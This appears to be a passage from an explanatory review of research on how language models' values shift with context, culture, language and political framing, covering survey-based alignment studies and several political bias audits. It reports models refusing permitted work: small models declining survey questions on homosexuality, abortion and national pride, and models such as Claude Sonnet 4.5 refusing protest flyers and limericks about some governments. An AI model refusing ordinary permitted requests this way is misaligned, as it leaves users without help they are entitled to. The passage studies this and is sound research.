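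Changing the task might instead change the model's prediction of what the user wants. The user will read a vlog script aloud as their own words, and a Reddit post has to suit Reddit. A ghostwriter who picks the livelier country for a vlog shows what they think suits a vlog, but may not show what they think of the countries. This explains equally well why models from different companies shift in the same way, since all of them have learned what vlogs sound like. The paper also cites a test in which Anthropic found that a Claude model's preferences changed substantially depending on who was asking and how.

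Measured values might also change with the setting because the model is sensibly applying the same value to different circumstances. *Are We Aligned?* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) asked models how important values such as safety and privacy are in different kinds of software. Models mostly rated the values as extremely important in medical software, but ranked safety near the bottom for marketing and music or video streaming. A fault in a glucose monitor can injure someone, so even a person with perfectly stable values would rate safety higher for medical software than for music streaming. However, when the same models had to prioritise specific features, their choices often didn't match their ratings.

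Different circumstances can't easily explain why values shift between writing tasks, because a death in South Asia is equally bad whether the model is writing a school essay or a news article. They also can't explain why a chat about chess would alter a character's values. They are a more plausible explanation for shifts in agents, since a careful agent might act differently when a harness gives it tools whose effects it can't undo.

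*LLMs Contain Multitudes* acknowledges that it doesn't separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in its guesses about the user, but argues that its conclusion holds either way. That is right for safety testing, because testers need separate evidence that a model behaves well in each setting, whatever causes the change. But the cause matters for fixing the problem. A clearer instruction may be enough to correct a wrong guess, while changed values would probably need further training. If the model is responding sensibly to different stakes, no correction is needed.

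### An experiment to separate them

The existing experiments change the format, the likely audience and sometimes the stakes together. A better experiment would vary each separately. For example, to study how Claude chooses between preventing a death and preventing an AI system from copying itself, researchers could ask for either a school essay or a news article. They could say that the teacher or editor hopes for a piece about the dangers of AI, hopes for one about saving lives, or has no preference. They could also vary the stated number of people the AI system would be expected to harm.

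| What changes, with the rest held fixed | If the setting changes the model's values | If the model is guessing what the user wants | If the model applies one value to different circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essay or news article | The choice changes | Little change | Little change |
| What the teacher or editor hopes for | Little change | The choice follows the hope | Little change |
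| Number of people at risk | No clear prediction | Little change | The choice follows the number |

If more than one explanation is true, the experiment would estimate how much each contributes. The researchers would need to repeat every version with the options in both orders and with several wordings to measure how much the choices vary when nothing important has changed.

The first row is the hardest to interpret. Even if the prompt says that the teacher has no preference, a model may assume that school essays should sound responsible. To test this, researchers could ask for the essay and then, separately, ask which of two programmes to fund, noting that the decision need not match the essay. If the school-essay effect disappears from the decision, the model was probably writing what it thought an essay required. If the effect remains, the model may have changed its priorities, or it may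 be staying consistent with what it wrote. Having the model read someone else's essay before deciding would help distinguish between these two explanations.

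## Language, country and culture

A user's language and country are also part of the context. Anthropic found that Claude writes more warmly in Hindi than in Russian, but this only compares Claude's responses with each other. Calling a model "Western" compares it with people, because it implies that the model's answers are closer to those of Western populations than to those of others. Testing that claim requires survey data from many countries and a way to measure how similar the answers are.

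### Measuring similarity to a country

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, with the share of respondents in each country who chose each answer. The researchers asked one Anthropic model the questions and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer.

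They then scored each question by one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far two distributions are from their own average. If P is the model's distribution, Q is the country's and M is halfway between them,

similarity = 1 − √(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)),

where each sum runs over the answer options. Identical distributions score 1, and distributions with no overlap score 0.

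Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10%, while a country splits evenly. The halfway distribution is 70/30. The first sum is 0.168 and the second is 0.126, so their average is 0.147, the distance is 0.383 and the similarity is about 0.62. Natural logarithms would give 0.68, so scores are comparable only between studies that use the same base. A model that gave "no" a probability of 90% would also score 0.62. The measure also ignores the order of the options, so swapping "agree strongly" for "agree" lowers the score as much as swapping it for "disagree strongly".

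Durmus and colleagues averaged these scores over all the questions for each country, under three conditions. They asked the questions as written, asked how someone from a named country would respond, or translated the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish.

With the plain English questions, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its answers could still differ greatly from those of people in even the most similar country. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians preferred the economy, while the model gave that answer a probability of 1.35%.

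Naming a country generally moved the model's answers towards those of people in that country, sometimes much too far. About 31% of both Russians and Americans said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked how a Russian would respond. It gave "morally acceptable" only 0.5%, though 42.1% of Russians chose it. Translating the questions had less effect. Even in Russian, the model's answers stayed closer to those of Americans and Canadians than to those of Russians.

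### Placing models on a map of cultures

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) uses a map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed to compare countries. The map converts answers to ten survey questions, on subjects such as religion, abortion and trust, into two coordinates. One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and gender equality. The other runs from traditional to secular values.

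Tao and colleagues asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, the ten questions and compared their answers with survey data from 107 countries and territories. All five models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o's answers were 0.20 units from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's.

The researchers then told the models to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country. This brought GPT-4o's answers closer to those of real residents for 71% of the countries, and GPT-4 Turbo's for 81%. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose to 2.43. GPT-4o evidently imitated Finns inaccurately, even though its default answers resembled theirs.

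Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test in English on twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small open ones. Every model they could place on the map, including four Chinese ones, fell on the self-expression side. The exact positions were much less informative. GPT-4o was farther from the smaller GPT-4o mini than from Claude.

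To check whether such differences exceeded the noise, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a ratio for each model and question. They added the standard deviation of a model's answers across repeated runs to the standard deviation across 30 prompts, then divided the sum by the standard deviation of the twelve models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 usable model-question pairs (42%). For those pairs, a single answer can't reliably distinguish the model from the average model.

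This problem is less serious than it sounds, because researchers can average over many prompts, as Tao and colleagues did. The ratio also depends on which models are compared, since the same noise would look worse among twelve similar models. Averaging over wordings does not remove the effect of tone, however. Nguyen and Ahmad averaged each position over ten wordings, yet switching from a neutral to a friendly or combative tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units, about as far as GPT-4o was from the average country in the earlier study. Another small model, Qwen2.5-3B, moved by no more than 0.11.

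Two models could not be placed on the map because they refused some of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, on national pride. These are among the questions that best separate countries, so the refusals remove useful data. AceGPT's refusal also prevented a simple test of whether training on Arabic text moves a model towards Arab countries.

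### Whether "Western" describes the model or the test

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) used five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to test three assumptions behind this kind of research.

A test of values should be stable, meaning that small changes in format should not change the result. Khan and colleagues took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and either reversed the order of the options or asked models for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

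They also tried a less direct test, in which models judged cover letters for jobs. GPT-4o rewrote each letter in two versions, one for each end of a cultural dimension, such as individualism and collectivism. The six dimensions came from Geert Hofstede's research on national cultures. Rating the letters separately instead of side by side significantly changed the preferences on three of the six dimensions. Asking for reasons first also changed three, as did assigning the model a different role, such as career coach instead of hiring manager. Changing the number of points on the rating scale changed five. Some of these changes could be reasonable, because a career coach and a hiring manager may look for different things in a letter, but there is no similar reason for preferences to change when a list of options is reversed.

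The second assumption is that a match on a few topics predicts a match on others. Khan and colleagues had the models answer Hofstede's survey as people from 65 countries. They grouped the countries by all six dimensions, then regrouped them using every smaller set of dimensions. With only one or two dimensions, the groupings agreed with the full one about as well as random groupings would. The same was true of the human data, so this seems to be a fact about national cultures more than a defect in models. Still, it undermines any inference from a model's tolerance of divorce, for example, to its views on authority. (The comparison between models and people is weaker, because each model answered for a different 13 countries, and some of the groupings could reflect which model answered.)

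The third is steerability, or whether a prompt can make a model answer like people from a given country. With a standard instruction, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. A prompt optimised on examples of human answers reduced this ratio to 1.94. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from another country represent a population better than a model does.

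That comparison probably understates how much people differ. GlobalOpinionQA records how whole countries answered, and national averages tend to be close together because individual extremes cancel out. If half a country answers 1 and half answers 4, the average is 2.5 and every citizen is 1.5 away from it. A fairer benchmark would include the distance between a country's average and an individual resident's answers.

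Khan and colleagues also retested the claim in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that added that option. Forcing a choice therefore affected the result, as it did on the political compass. The neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o is unbiased, since a model could learn to say that all lives are equal and still favour some countries when it has to choose.

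The word "Western" can also mislead because a model's default answers may be closer to how it portrays Americans than to what Americans say. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro how appropriate people find 15 behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, in each of ten situations. They compared the answers with ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. When the prompt named no society, three of the models gave ratings closest to the ones they gave for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest. When these default ratings were compared with people's actual ratings, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest of the 90 societies, depending on the model.

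The evidence supports the fairly narrow claim that most models give answers on the self-expression side of the map when asked a standard set of survey questions in English. It doesn't show that they favour Western positions on other subjects or would favour Western applicants for a job. Khan and colleagues see some value in such tests, but they recommend that researchers register their plans in advance and try to disprove their own results.

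### Language and country are different cues

Many countries share a language, many people speak several, and someone may write to a model in English because their job requires it. Neither language nor nationality determines what a person values. Eriksson and colleagues could test country separately from language because survey respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had filled in the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the difference between the two countries' answers, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic.

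In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested the cues separately, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 combinations of language and country. They asked each question in the local language with no other information, with the user's country added ("I am from Egypt"), with an instruction to answer as if from that country, or as a request to predict how someone from there would answer. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the answers to the human ones, compared with a plain English question. Distances run from 0 to 1, and a negative number means the answers moved further from the human ones.

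| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| User's country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Answer as if from the country | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Predict someone's answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Even in the best results, the gap shrank by only about a fifth. Some of the remaining gap is unavoidable because Wedgwood and colleagues compared one answer from the model with the spread of answers in a country. If people split evenly between yes and no, either answer from the model leaves a gap of 0.5.

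Changing the language moved the models' answers by 0.105 to 0.137 on average, but mostly not towards those of the people who speak it. A language can therefore change a model's answers a lot without making them more representative of its speakers, which helps to reconcile studies that seem to disagree about how much language matters. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), the prompt's language accounts for five times as much of the structured variation in political neutrality as the choice of model. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, which covers ten models and eleven languages, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn report that naming a culture improves the match with survey respondents more than changing the language does, and that doing both is no better than naming the culture in English.

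One explanation is that models know more about other cultures than a change of language brings out. Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, found that models produced noticeably more local answers when the prompt gave explicit cultural context. Local languages sometimes help a little. When Eriksson and colleagues used them for 16 societies, the correlation between the models' estimates and the survey ratings rose by 0.04 to 0.12. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) reports uneven gains across 27 countries, with some models doing worse in the local language, so the method may change which countries the models represent less well without reducing the inequality between them.

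Naming the society also has limits. The models Eriksson and colleagues tested underestimated differences between societies by more than half. For a typical behaviour, the correlation between the estimates and the survey ratings across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33. The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this is because people write more explicitly about cultural differences in conduct that some find vulgar. Models may therefore exaggerate differences that people often write about, as with Russians and premarital sex, and understate those that people rarely mention.

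### What a national average hides

All these scores represent a country as a single respondent or distribution. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) instead compared ten models with 50,116 individuals in 29 European countries and Israel. They measured how far each person's answers were from each model's on the survey questions about values and opinions that every model answered, then averaged the results into a score from 0 to 1.

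People with more education, people with higher incomes and less religious people agreed more with the models. The average score for Protestants was 0.051 higher than for Muslims, the widest gap between any two social groups. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was wider, at 0.090. Reweighting each country to have the same mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics hardly changed the differences between countries, so they don't explain those differences.

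Country alone accounted for between 7% and 28% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model. Adding 15 social characteristics, such as schooling, income and faith, raised this to between 28% and 43%, which still left most of the variation unexplained. Social scientists disagree about how to interpret such patterns. Wightman and colleagues cite Fischer and Schwartz, who argue that values vary much more within countries than between them, and Akaliyski and colleagues, who argue that nations are still powerful cultural units.

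A high average score doesn't necessarily mean good representation either. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest, 0.745, but it also tended to choose the middle of the scale. If a population's answers were spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that always answered 3 would score 0.76 and one that always answered 1 would score 0.60. The first model would look more representative only because no answer is more than two points from 3.

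### Cultural values inside a task

A model can also change the values in a text when nobody has asked it about values. Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022), in *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, gave GPT-3 laws, speeches and other texts from several countries and asked for a summary, or for an explanation simple enough for a seven-year-old. Readers can check the model's output against the original text, whereas a questionnaire offers no similar reference.

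When given part of Australia's firearms law, GPT-3 produced a warning about lost freedoms. It turned a 2015 speech by Angela Merkel about admitting refugees into an argument for limiting immigration, and an official French text on secularism into an anti-Muslim manifesto. Johnson and colleagues link these changes to American opinion and to GPT-3's training data, which was 93% English. In the World Values Survey, for example, 69.5% of Americans ranked freedom above security, compared with 51.2% of Australians. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) looks back on the study and describes GPT-3's "accent" as its "normative centre of gravity".

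Some of the errors look more like incompetence. GPT-3 described a passage from Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* as a call to rape, which is not a mainstream American reading. It also missed the point of a speech by Malcolm X, who was American. The researchers chose the texts themselves, ran each one only three to five times and didn't compare error rates for matched American and foreign texts. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but the method is worth repeating on current models because people use them to summarise documents far more often than to answer surveys.

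Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked three models for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, on behalf of users from ten countries. Two other models rated how individualist the advice was, from 1 to 5. On average, the advice scored 0.76 points higher than answers to related survey questions in the same countries. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. Only for Japan was the advice less individualist than the survey answers, by 0.43 points, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded.

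A model could produce the Japanese result without stereotyping. If it gave everyone identical advice with a score of 3.5, the gap between the advice and survey scores would be +1.5 in a country that scored 2 on the survey and −0.5 in one that scored 4. It is also unclear whether a 3 for a piece of advice means the same as a 3 from a survey. Comparing the same model's advice under different prompts avoids both problems. When the user's country stayed the same, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice slightly less individualist and Gemini's slightly more individualist, by about 0.14 points each. GPT-5.4's advice did not change significantly.

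*ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and five models responded to 56 values from Schwartz's work, in scenarios where a model would be used for healthcare, education, collaborative writing or public services. The 112 participants came from the United States, Britain, Canada, Germany, France, Australia and India, with four people for each combination of country and scenario. People often endorsed national security, for example, while the models largely rejected it.

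The researchers reduced each response to "agree" or "disagree" and compared people with models using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. DeepSeek-R1 had the best average, 0.529, and every model scored lowest for India. This doesn't mean that DeepSeek-R1 and the participants agreed only 53% of the time. Shen and colleagues coded "disagree" as 1, so the standard formula measures how well the two sides match on the values they *reject*:

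F1 = 2 × (values both reject) / (values people reject + values the model rejects).

Suppose people reject 6 of the 56 values, a model rejects 10, and 4 of these are the same. F1 is 8/16, or 0.5, although the people and the model agree on 48 values (86%). A country whose participants rejected few values could easily get a low score. The result for India comes from only 16 participants, so it is a reason to investigate further but doesn't establish how Indians differ from models.

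### Adapting to local norms or staying constant

Even a perfect measure of similarity wouldn't determine how similar a model should be to a population. Wedgwood and colleagues stress that a better match with a survey doesn't make an answer morally correct or a social ideal. Matching a population literally would also be an odd way to treat users. A model that randomly told 31% of Russians that premarital sex was unacceptable and 42% that it was fine would match the survey but give contradictory answers to people who asked the same question.

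One reason for a model to adapt is that its default isn't neutral. Tao and colleagues worry that people who write emails with a model's help may convey attitudes they don't hold, and that these small effects could gradually change a culture. Good advice also depends on how other people will react. Someone who wants to refuse a manager's request needs to know what counts as rude in their own workplace, and a model that suggests the same wording to everyone will sometimes get its users into trouble.

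Keeping a model's values constant across countries protects people who disagree with their neighbours. A woman in India who asks whether to keep her job after she marries may be asking because she disagrees with her family, and a model that moves towards the national average would favour the majority's view over hers. Her nationality is weak evidence of what she wants. Local opinion may also support treating some people worse than others, and a model that follows it would give users less support for their rights because of where they live.

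The model can avoid part of the conflict by describing local norms without adopting them. It could explain how the woman's relatives might react and what she could lose by leaving or keeping the job, while giving her own wishes as much weight as it would give a German woman's. But she may still ask what she should do, and the model's answer will then depend on how much weight it gives family duty. Johnson and colleagues favour moral value pluralism, the view that legitimate values can conflict but not every moral position is equally acceptable. That rules out simply copying the local majority, but it doesn't determine how to weigh her career against her family.

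Models have the most reason to adapt to local culture on etiquette, where convention largely determines the right answer, and the least on someone's basic rights. But even on etiquette, a model has to know the convention, and Eriksson and colleagues' results suggest that current models often don't. A model that tries to adapt to Algeria may therefore follow conventions that few Algerians would recognise. It would often do better to ask the user what the people around them expect.

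## Political audits and the choice of a neutral point

People within one country also disagree about politics, so anyone who calls a model politically biased needs a standard for an unbiased answer. Auditors have compared models with voters and parties, checked whether an answer gives both sides, and tested whether a model treats opposing requests alike. Their findings depend on which reference point they use, which tasks they set and how they code the replies.

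### From opinion polls to writing requests

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset built from 1,498 questions in Pew Research Center surveys, and used it to compare models' answers with those of different groups of Americans. Some models trained on human feedback expressed little more than the dominant view of certain groups. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, for example, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. A model can therefore lean towards a group and still misrepresent it by leaving out the disagreement within it.

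Few people ask a chatbot to fill in a survey, and a model's multiple-choice position on the Political Compass test can reverse when it writes freely. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) therefore started from real requests for writing help. They extracted 212 issues and 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", from conversations with chatbots. They combined every issue with every template in neutral, positive and negative versions, which made 2.49 million prompts.

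They tested eight models on a sample of 1,000 templates. Llama 3.1 70B sorted all the replies, including its own, into five categories ranging from only arguments in favour to only arguments against, plus a sixth for refusals. If at least half of a model's replies to the neutral prompts on an issue fell into one category, they counted that category as the model's default stance. Every model had a default stance on at least 70% of the issues. GPT-4o mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues. It was neutral on 69 of these and took a side on the other 111. Almost everyone would want it to take a side on some of those 111, such as domestic violence.

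For 20 issues, Röttger and colleagues could compare the models with American voters who had answered the same question on iSideWith, a political quiz website. They subtracted the share of voters against a policy from the share in favour, and scored the models' texts the same way, on a scale from −1 to 1. On average, the models' scores differed from those of Democratic voters by about 0.3 and from those of Republican voters by about 0.8.

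A model can be closer to one party's voters without being biased towards them. On legalising same-sex marriage, Democrats scored +0.96 and Republicans −0.24. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score 0, so this method would place it closer to Republicans. The actual models scored between +0.91 and +0.95. On the death penalty, Democratic voters were almost evenly split (−0.04), while the models scored around −0.5, further to the left than either party's voters.

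### Two audits with different headlines

In June 2026, The Washington Post published an audit by Schaul (2026), *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*. It put questions written by political scientists to six models and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter then recorded whether the answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Google's usually gave both sides.

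*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Swedish election, combined 107 political issues with 77 templates from IssueBench, translated into Swedish. With three versions of each prompt and six models, this made 148,302 requests. Chalmers University of Technology summarised the study in an October press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). Only Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, stood apart, mainly on migration, crime and gender.

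The table compares the five companies whose models appeared in both audits. The Post's percentages come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The Swedish columns give the number of issues, out of 107, on which at least half of a model's texts were neutral or gave only supporting arguments.

| Company | Post: answers with only left-leaning arguments | Sweden: mostly neutral | Sweden: mostly one-sided support |
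|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 77 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 11 | 38 |
| Anthropic | 43% | 31 | 21 |
| xAI | 40% | 9 | 50 |
| Google | 7% | 43 | 27 |

OpenAI's model was the most one-sided in the American audit and the most balanced in the Swedish one. The Post tested newer models from Anthropic and Google, which could explain some of the contrast between the audits. But both audits tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, so version changes can't explain all of it.

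The Post asked the models direct questions, such as whether to overturn the Supreme Court's Citizens United decision on corporate spending in elections, and limited answers to 30 words, which left little room for a second side. Anthropic objected that Claude usually has more space for context, and OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. The limit can't fully explain the one-sided answers, however, because Google's model included both sides in 93% of its answers.

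The Swedish study had models write essays, speeches, policy briefs and similar texts. These leave more room for balance, but the wording of the prompts often discouraged it. One of the "neutral" prompts was for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. A helpful writer would argue for the euro whatever they thought of it. This probably helps explain why no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 issues.

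Arguing for whatever the prompt proposes could also push a model's average position towards the political middle, because the model would support left-wing and right-wing policies alike. Its average may then look moderate even if few of its texts are balanced. On a scale from −2 (only opposing arguments) to +2 (only supporting ones), the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender, +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, and +0.63 on making prison sentences available for children.

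The Post's reporter decided whether each answer counted as left or right. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* objects that scepticism about tariffs was a standard Republican position before Donald Trump and did not become left-wing when the party changed its mind. The Post also asked each question five times and had a model code the answers. The model agreed with the reporter in 98% of cases, which shows that the coding was consistent but doesn't answer the objection.

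Bruinsma and colleagues avoided this problem by coding texts as for or against a specific proposal. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to code the texts, and a human check of 540 of them was unfinished when they published. Models seem to be especially poor at judging political labels. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and recognised 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Such errors are a bigger concern for audits that use a model to code left and right, because deciding whether a text supports the euro is easier than placing it on a political scale.

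The Post counted an answer as neutral if it gave both sides. The Swedish study compared each model with the country's eight parliamentary parties, whose positions came from online guides that match voters with parties. Each party scored −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each of 97 issues. The study measured the distance between the party's score and the model's average score on each issue, then averaged these distances over all the issues.

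Parties could not score 0, so a model that wrote only balanced texts, and therefore scored 0 on every issue, would be closer to parties with milder answers, whatever their politics. On each issue, it would be 1 point from a party that always chose "agree" or "disagree", and 2 points from one that always chose "completely agree" or "completely disagree".

All six models were nearest to the centre-left Social Democrats, at distances of 1.45 to 1.52. But the distances from OpenAI's model to the Social Democrats and the Center Party differed by less than 0.001, and Grok was almost as close to the conservative Moderates as to the Social Democrats. No difference between parties was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so Bruinsma and colleagues don't claim that any model supports a party. The press release's term "middle-ground" reasonably describes the averages,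 but it would be more convincing if the distances differed clearly from those of a model that wrote only balanced texts.

The political middle also differs between countries. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that Sweden is generally to the left of the United States on taxes and welfare. The Post counted support for a single-payer health system as left-leaning, but Swedes already have tax-funded health care, so the same answer could be uncontroversial there.

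The two audits do agree that Grok is to the right of the other models. In the Post's test, it gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, even though 40% of its answers were exclusively left-leaning. In Sweden, it scored +1.55 on allowing the deportation of dual citizens, while the other models averaged +0.68. Some of that gap may come from style, since Grok gave one-sided support more often than any other model. Its score of −0.46 on a third legal gender is better evidence of a political difference, because the prompt invited support and most of the other models gave it.

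An average can hide large differences on a single issue like this one. The Social Democrats and three parties to their right completely opposed a third legal gender. On this issue, the models with "middle" positions overall agreed with the Left Party, the Greens and the Center Party, while Grok leaned the same way as the Social Democrats.

The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) describes a Danish audit in which political scientists asked models to take positions on statements from election quizzes, then placed the models on an economic and a libertarian–authoritarian axis. The statements resemble the Swedish ones, but these models had to take a position, so they couldn't score as balanced by presenting both sides.

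### Requests to criticise political leaders

An audit can also test whether a model helps equally with requests about different governments. The Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's content moderation decisions, tested ten models this way in March 2026 for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It compared requests about five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with requests about five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). It asked the models to write a protest flyer or a satirical limerick about a leader or institution, answer yes-or-no questions about one, or produce text that justified or satirised violence against one.

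The models refused 34% of the requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. There was no significant difference for the other two kinds of request. The averages also combine models that behaved very differently.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
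| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Press accounts omitted some of this detail. The Associated Press story on ABC News, *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), opens by reporting that Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles but not one about the leaders of China, Thailand or Saudi Arabia. This is accurate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote all ten flyers about Trump and Charles and none about the other three leaders. But Claude Opus 4.1 also refused 47.5% of the flyers and limericks about Chile, Japan, Britain and the United States. The story calls Claude a chatbot, but the Oversight Board tested the underlying models through developer services and warned that this did not simulate a chatbot.

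Euronews' headline, *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026), is less accurate. The permissive group includes Japan and Taiwan, and Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. When models gave opinions, they were also more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments. They advised against protesting more often for restrictive places than for permissive ones, but 57% of their explanations for restrictive places mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places.

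The Oversight Board's report appears to contain an error. Its table of refusals of requests about Taiwan lists a 25% rate for Gemini 3 Flash, but the text reports that this model refused none of them. Putting the model names in alphabetical order, while leaving the numbers in place, makes the table match the text and assigns the 25% to DeepSeek-V3.

The difference between the two groups of countries is large, but restrictive laws aren't the only possible reason. The flyer prompt placed the protest in the country concerned. A flyer attacking the king could put a protester in Thailand in prison, so a model might refuse in order to protect the user. The Oversight Board worries about someone in Brisbane who wants to protest against the Chinese government, but testing that would require a prompt set there. Limericks carry less of this risk, and models refused them less often than flyers. The Board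 acknowledges that it can't tell whether the refusals come from training data, later training or deliberate restrictions.

The Board also coded balanced answers differently from the Post. If a model gave roughly equal reasons for and against supporting a government without answering yes or no, the Board counted the answer as a refusal, while the Post would have counted it as presenting both sides.

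### How companies define bias

OpenAI and Anthropic both published political evaluations in late 2025, and their definitions of bias differ. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) looks for five faults in a reply:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side when several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for only one
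- refusing a political question without a valid reason

OpenAI tested its models on about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies from 0 to 1, where lower means less biased. GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

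These numbers are easier to use for comparing versions than for judging how biased a model is. Even the replies OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most people use ChatGPT for things other than politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, a rate of 0.01% would mean that one in ten political responses was biased.

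Anthropic instead gives a model pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* gives the example of asking for one argument that the Affordable Care Act strengthens health care and another that it weakens health care. The evaluation checks whether the two replies are equally detailed and engaged, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refuses either request. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared well with competing models in Anthropic's results.

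A model can do well on this test and still take sides by default. It might write equally good essays for and against the Affordable Care Act when asked for each, but give only left-leaning arguments when someone asks whether the law is a good idea. Anthropic's result is therefore compatible with the Post's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers. OpenAI's evaluation should catch such one-sided answers, because they fit the fourth fault it measures. This makes it harder to attribute the disagreement over the Post's result for OpenAI's model to differing definitions alone.

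Both companies used their own models as graders. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one reply was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The two graders thus differed on whether avoiding a request counts as bias. Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition, as Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes.

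### Slant as readers see it

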